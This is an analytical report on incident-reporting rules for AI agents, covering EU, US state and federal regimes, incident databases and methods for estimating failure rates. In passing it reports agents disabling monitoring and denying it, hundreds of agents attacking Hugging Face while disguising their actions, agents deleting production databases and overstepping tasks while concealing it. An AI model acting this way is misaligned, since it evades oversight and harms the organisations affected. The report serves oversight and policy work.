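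Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must already track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code. It calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The two-day limit is for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to start the two-day period, according to ALLAI's *GPAI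 COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Of the two EU duties, Article 55 is more relevant to agents for now because it doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. Its weakness is that the developer may never hear about an incident. If the manufacturer's agent causes serious harm, the manufacturer sees it first and has no duty under Article 55 to tell anyone.

### Three states with one definition

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its list of "critical safety incidents" has four entries, which appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025):

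- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

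A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

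California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act (final text in the State Senate's *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use almost the same definition as SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI and the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

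The states differ mainly in how soon a developer must report. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's test environment on 1 March and causes a fatal accident. On 10 March the developer finds logs that make the connection likely, and on 20 March it confirms the connection. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, so the report is due on 13 March. California allows 15 days from discovery. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the California duty as applying only once an incident has definitely happened, which would make the report due on 4 April.

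No deadline starts before the developer notices something, so a short deadline does little without good monitoring. A developer that didn't look at its logs until June would have nothing to report until June. The three states partly allow for this by also letting members of the public report incidents, and outside reports can matter a great deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

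New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are modest sums for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty clause names only these large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The public will instead see anonymised summaries, which the states must produce every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

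### Why the definition decides the outcome

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the best-known voluntary definition of an AI incident. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates human rights or certain legal rights. The OECD uses the same definition in its 2025 common reporting framework, which it intends as a benchmark for reports from different countries and industries. In its draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission aims to align EU reporting with the OECD's framework where possible.

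The EU's definition is similar, but it adds the word "serious" to most of the harms. Such differences in wording can determine whether a company has to report an incident. The table applies the three definitions to hypothetical events, assuming that the law covers the kind of AI system involved.

| Event | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays a supplier €1,860 twice | Arguably, as harm to property | No, because the harm isn't serious | No |
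| An agent cuts off a region's electricity for six hours and nobody is hurt | Yes | Doubtful, because the disruption is reversible | No, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A thief copies a model's weights but hasn't used them | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| A model secretly disables its developer's monitoring, with no harm so far | No | Probably not | Yes, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |

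The third row is the strangest, because the three states require a report of stolen weights only after somebody has been hurt. An early warning would be especially valuable, since nobody can reliably get the weights back once a thief has a copy. According to the California committee's analysis, lawmakers answered the bill's opponents partly by narrowing certain categories to incidents that result in actual harm.

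Deception is the only category in the state laws that doesn't require harm, but it may still produce few reports. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring tool this year, and that one of them denied it. To decide whether such a case is reportable, the developer has to judge whether it materially raised the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer looking at a missing alert has no obvious way to judge this, and the developer has a strong incentive to conclude that it didn't raise the risk materially.

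Sidhu and colleagues point out that it is also unsettled whether harm from one model in many places counts as one incident or many. Suppose agents built on the same model evade their users' control at 1,000 companies and destroy $2 million of property at each, for a total of $2 billion. Counted as a single incident, this passes the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but counted as 1,000 incidents, each falls far below it.

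There is also no agreement on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition, but notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Including near misses has little downside for researchers who want to learn from failures, but including them in a law creates a legal duty to report them and possibly fines for not doing so.

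### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four categories of reportable incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

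The deception category is harder to rule out because some of the agents disguised their own actions. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, since these agents were being tested on hacking. Even then, the incident would be reportable only if someone could show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

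OpenAI notified the EU, but the AI Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the break-in arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Opening an investigation after a report that may not have been required could make other companies more hesitant to report voluntarily.

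Companies that decide for themselves when to disclose incidents often do so late. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised to Australia and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The EU allows incomplete first reports so that companies can report before their investigations are finished.

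### The White House's demand

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for AI companies to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and similar events.

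The demand is much broader than the state laws. It would presumably cover the visa applications, which harmed nobody and so fall outside every category in SB 53. But "immediately" is too vague to work as a deadline. A developer needs to know whether to report on first suspicion or after confirming what happened, and which of the thousands of odd things its models do in a test count as incidents. To be useful, Michael's process will need rules for both.

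A separate reporting channel already exists for the narrower class of control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. In practices published that month, NIST, NSA and CISA invite organisations to send them information about these incidents and about near misses. Reporting is voluntary, and this is the only one of the US arrangements that clearly covers near misses.

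A good federal process could also replace some of the state reports. The text of SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that follows the designated federal standard then complies with the state law. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though New York would still require a copy of each report. A vague federal requirement for immediate disclosure would be hard to designate, because nobody could tell whether it was equivalent to a 72-hour deadline.

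### Microsoft's proposal for deployers

Microsoft's December 2026 framework, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, proposed that a company deploying another company's model should generally be the one to report a critical incident. As Zorz describes it, the deployer would send the government a first notice within 72 hours of confirming the incident. A single intake point would pass the report on, so the deployer wouldn't have to report separately to regulators for AI, cybersecurity, privacy and its own industry.

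Microsoft's threshold includes stolen or extracted model weights, containment failures that affect national security, and safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to a third party. Microsoft would therefore count the theft of weights even before anyone was hurt, which the states do not. Failed attacks would not count, and the invoice agent's duplicate payments probably wouldn't either, because the manufacturer itself bears most of the loss. If the agent sent false bank details to hundreds of suppliers and they lost millions, the manufacturer would have to report it.

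A good argument for giving deployers this duty is that they are usually the first to see the harm, but they often lack the evidence to explain it. A report from the manufacturer could state what happened and how much it cost, but perhaps not why it happened, because the developer may hold the model's reasoning traces. Microsoft also sells AI models and services to deployers, so its proposal would move some of the work to its customers, although it also deploys other companies' models and would have to report on those. A fairer version would also require the developer to preserve its records and answer the deployer's questions.

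The weakest part of the requirement is that the reporting period starts only when an incident is confirmed. An agent that removes a monitoring tool and denies it can delay confirmation for weeks, and a company that would rather not report can take its time confirming. New York's period starts at "reasonable belief", which is harder to delay.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, published its recommendations on 18 September 2026. It argues that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government testers. Each recommendation addresses a problem in the 2026 incidents or in the laws.

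| GovAI's recommendation | The problem |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | The EU Act covers none, and the state laws cover only certain deception |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in began in an evaluation, and Article 73 covers only systems on the EU market |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only on terms that OpenAI accepted |
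| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could not tell that OpenAI's agents were attacking it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some incidents come to light only months later, as the false police tip did |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | A frank report can help someone sue or prosecute the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic's model filed visa applications in May and again in August |

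The second recommendation would change less in the United States than in the EU. California, New York and Illinois already ask developers to state whether an incident involved internal use, so their laws clearly cover it. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law because the harm was too small, and adding evaluations to the law's scope would not have changed that. The first recommendation would bring such an incident within the law, provided that lawmakers define a near miss to include an event that did some harm and could easily have done much more.

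The third recommendation is the most demanding. Even the EU, which received a report on Hugging Face, doesn't require an independent outside investigation or a routine exchange of lessons between developers. Regulators would have to find investigators who understand both hacking and language models, and few people do.

### Reporting beyond frontier models

GovAI's proposals concern companies that build the most advanced models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) of the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argue that this leaves out much of the danger from agents. They object that a threshold based on computing power does not reflect what an agent is allowed to do. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it is used.

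By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded tools were for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many of these agents supported finance and business operations, as the invoice agent does. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions.

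Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, including deployers, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next, that could adapt its strategy as it spread. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with it, so a law that requires only developers to report will miss such incidents.

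The criticism of compute thresholds is correct for small and open models, but the claim that the thresholds cannot account for agents is too strong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, and a lower threshold for harm would have brought the attack within SB 53 without any new test for agents. Compute thresholds fail when the model is small or the fault lies in the scaffold. For example, if the manufacturer's retry code sends every payment twice, the model's developer has nothing to report.

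Collecting more reports would not automatically make them more reliable. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no dependable way to prevent this. They also want standards for reports and their analysis, including how investigators disclose conflicts of interest.

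### Objections and replies

A broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. If 5,000 companies that use agents each reported one near miss a week, they would send 260,000 reports a year. At half an hour per report, reading them all would take about 75 people working full time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that badly designed reporting mechanisms can be too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

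Whether near-miss reports would overwhelm a regulator depends on who has to report. If ten frontier developers each reported 100 near misses a year, one person could read all 1,000 reports in about three months. GovAI's proposal would therefore be manageable, but requiring every deployer to report every near miss would not be. A regulator could require deployers to report only serious harm and let them submit near misses voluntarily on a short form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries to consider how mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

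Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. Exempting reports from public-records laws protects companies only partially, because one state agency can still share them with another. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can seek fines under the state's Act. In Illinois, the attorney general receives reports directly.

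A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company won't suffer certain consequences for what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

A narrow safe harbour could stop a regulator from fining a company for an honest mistake in an early report, or stop a plaintiff from using the report as evidence, but the victim could still sue using its own logs. A broad one could remove the company's liability for the harm itself, leaving a business in Hugging Face's position to pay for the damage because the attacker's developer had reported it candidly. The narrow kind is enough to answer the objection about frank reports. It should lapse if the company reports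 late or leaves out something important, since it would otherwise reward late and incomplete reporting.

The threat of prosecution may also be smaller than companies fear. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is difficult to show when an agent acted by itself. Prosecutors would therefore give up less by agreeing to a safe harbour, but this is also a reason to question why companies need one.

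Security is a more practical worry. A report that explains how an agent escaped its sandbox could teach someone else to do the same, and a central collection of such reports would attract hackers. Microsoft's single intake point would increase that risk by keeping everything in one place. Developers can reduce the risk by sending less at first. SB 53's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer can provide all of that without revealing the method, then send the technical details through a secure channel, preferably after fixing the fault. The states must also omit from their annual summaries anything that would endanger public safety or a developer's cybersecurity.

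For small deployers, the main cost is finding out whether they have to report. A form like California's might take an hour to fill in, but if the manufacturer pays a lawyer €300 an hour to spend five hours on the definitions, the advice costs €1,500, nearly as much as the duplicate payment. Other laws add to the work. IAPP's *Four clocks, one incident* describes how one event can set off several EU notification deadlines, which start at different times and apply to different organisations. The data centre's deadline often starts first, and customers may not know it has started.

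Article 73 of the AI Act reduces the burden on certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, by requiring them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Microsoft's single intake point would help more, and so would the cheap reporting tools that Matias and Zhang recommend. A regulator could also publish worked examples with amounts, so that a finance director could see in a few minutes that a duplicate payment of €1,860 doesn't need to be reported but false bank details sent to 300 suppliers do.

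## Using incident records to correct risk estimates and tests

Once the manufacturer knows why its agent paid a supplier twice, it can correct its likelihood estimate, list of risks, safeguards and tests. If it assumed one duplicate in 100,000 payments and then finds four in 20,000, its estimate was 20 times too low. It should add split invoices to its list of risks, because nobody had thought of them, and search its older logs for earlier cases before rating their likelihood. It shouldn't subtract the old duplicates from its estimate until the safeguard against them, the unique payment reference, has worked during another slow night at the bank.

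The new test can start by replaying the incident. A simulated bank takes four seconds to answer, and the scorer checks that the records contain exactly one transfer. Passing this replay shows only that the company has fixed that night's fault, so the test also needs variations. In one, the bank makes the payment but its reply never arrives. In another, which would catch a repair that blocks legitimate payments, a supplier sends two genuine invoices for the same amount on the same day, and the agent should pay both.

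### Tests and assessments built from incidents

The clearest real case is the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real organisations, Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the exercise as a simulation that testers can repeat without attacking anyone.

A collection of incidents can also show what existing tests leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 public records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures without one, 87 of which had real consequences. In one, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still fail in this way. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, so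 they have an interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check this gap by reading the benchmark. They also use their records as starting points for new test scenarios.

METR used incidents directly to assess risk in its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026. It collected cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and concealed something. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This offers limited reassurance about other incidents, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies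 may have missed or withheld far more severe cases.

### How entries reach the public databases

Most companies have too few incidents of their own to learn much from, so they also need records of incidents elsewhere. The four best-known public collections work quite differently from one another.

| Collection | How entries arrive | Who classifies them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | People submit news articles and other documents | Human editors, with several optional sets of categories | 1,505 records on 17 June 2026 |
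| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software groups news articles about the same event | Language models | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Editors and the public propose incidents and controversies | Human editors | 2,249 records on 17 June 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | It reuses the AIID's records | Language models, using five sets of categories | No separate incidents |

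The AIID depends on a small group of enthusiasts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named people sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. One prolific contributor, quoted in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), stops looking for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or time runs out. The number of articles attached to a record is therefore a poor measure of the attention the incident received.

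The OECD monitor includes more kinds of entries than the AIID. Both recorded the case of a coding agent that deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. But the monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and its software applies that label broadly. For example, OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026) covers research findings and describes no event in which an agent did anything.

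The MIT tracker adds a severity rating to each AIID record. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance, was only 0.31. After some rewriting of its instructions, the best language model matched or exceeded the human level of agreement in all five sets of categories. Because the experts agreed so little on severity, matching them there is weak evidence that the model's severity ratings are reliable. A company that wants to know how bad an incident was should read the reports rather than rely on the rating.

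### How many incidents involve agents

There is no agreed figure, mainly because the collections define agents and incidents differently.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 695 | AIID and AIAAIC records up to June 2026, including systems whose users direct every step |
| 380 | Agent Incident Registry records from 2022 to September 2026 in which the agent acted, including demonstrations that harmed nobody |
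| 124 | The part of those 380 with real consequences for somebody |
| 44 | METR's cases of agents that acted against their users' intentions |

The first count comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched for product names, tags and words in titles, then checked a random 280 of the records their search had not matched and found 23 more agent incidents. If the rest of the unmatched records contain the same share, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the total is nearer 920. The two databases also overlap little. Among 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six were in both.

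For 2025 and 2026, the AIID's quarterly summaries are the closest thing to a running count. Globaia, which keeps its own list of AI failures, cites Stanford's AI Index for a total of 362 AIID incidents of every kind in 2025. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new records from February to April 2026 and put 12 in the groups for agents and cybersecurity. Atherton counted another 148 from May to July and put 11 in a combined group. Together, that is 23 of 257 records, or about 9%, but some of the 23 are about criminals using AI, and many of the 257 describe events from earlier years.

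The second half of 2026 will probably look very different. The AIID processed several of the summer's best-known agent incidents too late for the July summary, and by late November its incident numbers had passed 1,800.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

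Suppose that use of agents triples, incidents per use halve, and journalists become twice as likely to report each incident. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though the agents have become twice as safe.

Incident databases probably record only a small share of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up for the database and meet its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining incidents got through each stage, fewer than 2% would be recorded. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are much more likely than that to be recorded, while slow harms almost never are. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a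 chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report.

Editors' choices also affect the count. At least 15 of the AIID's 148 new records from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some local stories about fake election videos and searched for earlier ones. The search improved the database, but it also created an apparent surge in Kosovo incidents that reflects what one editor happened to read.

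Repeated reports inflate incident totals. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count an article about a lawsuit or a long analysis published weeks later as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

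It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, as one incident. It lists three break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests as three incidents, each with 16 attached reports. Both choices are reasonable, but a chart of incidents per month would make Anthropic's tests look three times as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

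Mengesha and colleagues also show how much the number of uses can matter. They estimated the number of conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
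| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The estimates suggest that harm increased overall even as each conversation became safer. They are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own products to every other company's. When Mengesha and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per use fell.

Trends can be more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when an analyst compares two years. But the bias in news coverage probably doesn't stay the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for agents, points out that public interest in AI rises along with its use, which exaggerates the growth in incidents. Later, as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that would once have been news.

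### What exposure data could look like

For agents, the missing figure is usually how much people use them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how an outsider could begin to estimate it. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. A language model sorted them into tools that read information, analyse it, or change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein then measured use by monthly downloads, which were available for about a quarter of the tools.

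Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools that change something, such as those that can delete a database or send money, rose from 27% to 65%. Even if total downloads had stayed the same, use of these tools would have grown 2.4 times. Analysts should therefore expect more incidents involving them even if each tool is as safe as before, and such a rise would not by itself show that agents have become more careless.

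Downloads are still a poor measure of the exposure an assessor needs to estimate. Someone who installs a tool may never run it, or may run it 60,000 times a month. The figures also leave out private copies and tools that run on a provider's own servers, and about 90% of the downloads are for software work. The manufacturer wrote its invoice agent's tools itself, so none of them would appear in the figures.

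Companies hold better figures. A developer can count tool calls, and a bank could count payments made by agents if its customers gave each agent separate credentials. Stein's work on payment tools was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. If banks reported monthly totals of agent payments and how many were disputed, a regulator could calculate the dispute rate without reading any company's logs.

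### Updating the invoice agent's failure rate

The manufacturer knows how many payments its own agent has made, so it can calculate a rate. The simplest method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. After *f* failures in *n* trials, the expected failure rate is

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For the IT department's 300 clean tests, this is the familiar 1/302, or 0.33%. Suppose that the agent then makes 20,000 live payments in two months, and the company records four wrong ones. The new estimate is

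(4 + 1) / (300 + 20,000 + 2) = 5/20,302 ≈ 0.025%.

The company should now expect 2.5 wrong payments a month instead of 33, with a 95% range from about 0.8 to 5. The four failures are good news because 300 tests could not rule out a much higher rate. The finance director may well think that the agent is getting worse, since there were no failures before.

The two estimates also differ in how much they depend on the prior. Because the tests produced no failures, the 0.33% estimate depends heavily on it, and a more optimistic prior would have given a lower figure. The second estimate hardly depends on the prior or the tests, and would still be 0.025% without the 300 tests.

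#### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that the company noticed every wrong payment. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. This was partly because nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and partly because many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other software. A monitor can easily detect that a service is down, but users were often the ones who reported a model's bad answers.

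These were faults in one company's cloud services, mostly from before agents were common, so the percentage may not apply to the invoice agent. It also covers only incidents that somebody noticed. If the manufacturer relied on automated alerts alone, and they missed 38.3% of failures, its four recorded failures would imply about 6.5. If they caught only one failure in five, there would have been 20, and the estimate would rise to

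(20 + 1) / 20,302 ≈ 0.10%,

or about ten wrong payments a month. The company can measure its detection rate by adding 50 known errors to a copy of its payment records and counting how many the usual checks find. Suppliers are also a biased source of reports. One that gets too little will complain at once, while one that gets paid twice may wait to be asked.

#### Live work unlike the tests

The formula also assumes that every payment is equally likely to fail. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 live invoices were in unusual currencies, and that all four failures were among them. The failure rate is then about 0.4% for those invoices and close to zero for the rest, so the average of 0.025% is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the company opens a foreign branch and half of its 10,000 monthly invoices are in unusual currencies, it should expect about 20 wrong payments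 a month.

Pooling tests with live payments can also make the agent look worse than it is on ordinary work, as it would if the IT department had filled its test set with forged invoices. The company should keep separate counts for each kind of invoice and each version of the agent, and combine them only when the failure rates look similar.

### What aviation's near-miss reports depend on

Recorded failures accumulate slowly, and near misses are usually more common. Aviation has collected reports of near misses systematically since 1976 through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report them in confidence. In December 1974, before the system existed, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake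 and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

| What made it work | Aviation | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient that cannot punish | NASA receives the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules | Partly present: US agencies invite voluntary reports |
| Protection for the reporter | The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents | No general protection |
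| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | Difficult, because few companies build the leading models |
| A witness who knows | The pilot usually notices the near miss | Often nobody notices |
| Common terms and procedures | Long established | No agreed standards |

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses involving AI. A government could fairly easily supply some of what is missing by appointing a neutral recipient for reports and promising limited protection to those who submit them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, was developing a confidential repository. The two incidents that companies gave METR anonymously suggest that some companies will share cases if they trust the recipient.

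Near misses that nobody witnesses are a harder problem. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain remembers it and has a personal reason to report it, but an agent's near miss may exist only as a few lines in a log that nobody reads. Matias and Zhang recount that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered incidents of their own. A confidential channel would not have helped with those until somebody looked for them. Developers would have to search their logs regularly, and the engineers who search them would need the same protection that pilots have.

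Even a successful reporting system would not provide incident rates. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its voluntary reports cannot show how often an event happens or whether it is becoming more common. Airlines calculate accident rates using separate records of flights. Near-miss reports would help the manufacturer find a risk such as the split invoices, but it would need its own payment counts to estimate how likely that risk is.

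### Fault trees and patterns across incidents

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. For the invoice agent, a duplicate payment happens if the bank is slow and the scaffold resends without checking, or if the model requests the payment twice. Suppose that the bank is slow for one payment in 5,000 and the scaffold always resends, while the model repeats a request once in 50,000 payments. The total is

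1/5,000 × 1 + 1/50,000 = 0.022%,

or about 2.2 duplicates a month. The tree shows that retraining the model would remove less than a tenth of them. Each investigated incident also improves the estimate for one branch.

Few people have tried this on AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Mylius in which language models used incident reports to propose causes for a fault tree. The proposals can only be as good as the reports. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked, and none of the records establishes what access the agent's tools had. Anything a model adds to fill these gaps is a guess, so its proposals are best used as questions for an investigator.

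Studies of many incidents at once are more common. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to the US financial regulator, and marked each incident as covered or missed. The manufacturer could likewise check whether its own list of risks covers each public incident that involved an agent with similar tools. This works even though the databases are incomplete, because one relevant incident is enough to reveal a missing risk.

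Comparisons between groups of incidents need more care. In one part of the registry, 8% of the records for AI assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. The two sets of records came from different mixes of sources, so this gap isn't good evidence that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous. Security researchers had contributed many of the assistant records by demonstrating a weakness without hurting anyone, while most of the records for autonomous agents described events in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each of four autonomy levels had the same mix of sources, the share of records involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increased. They don't treat the adjusted figures as reliable either, since some groups contained only one or two records.

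Wang and colleagues sorted the failures in their 695 incidents into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. How far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it varied with autonomy. This gives the manufacturer a reason to revise its severity ratings as well as its likelihoods when it raises the €5,000 approval limit, because the agent may make the same mistakes as before but with larger payments and no clerk to stop them.
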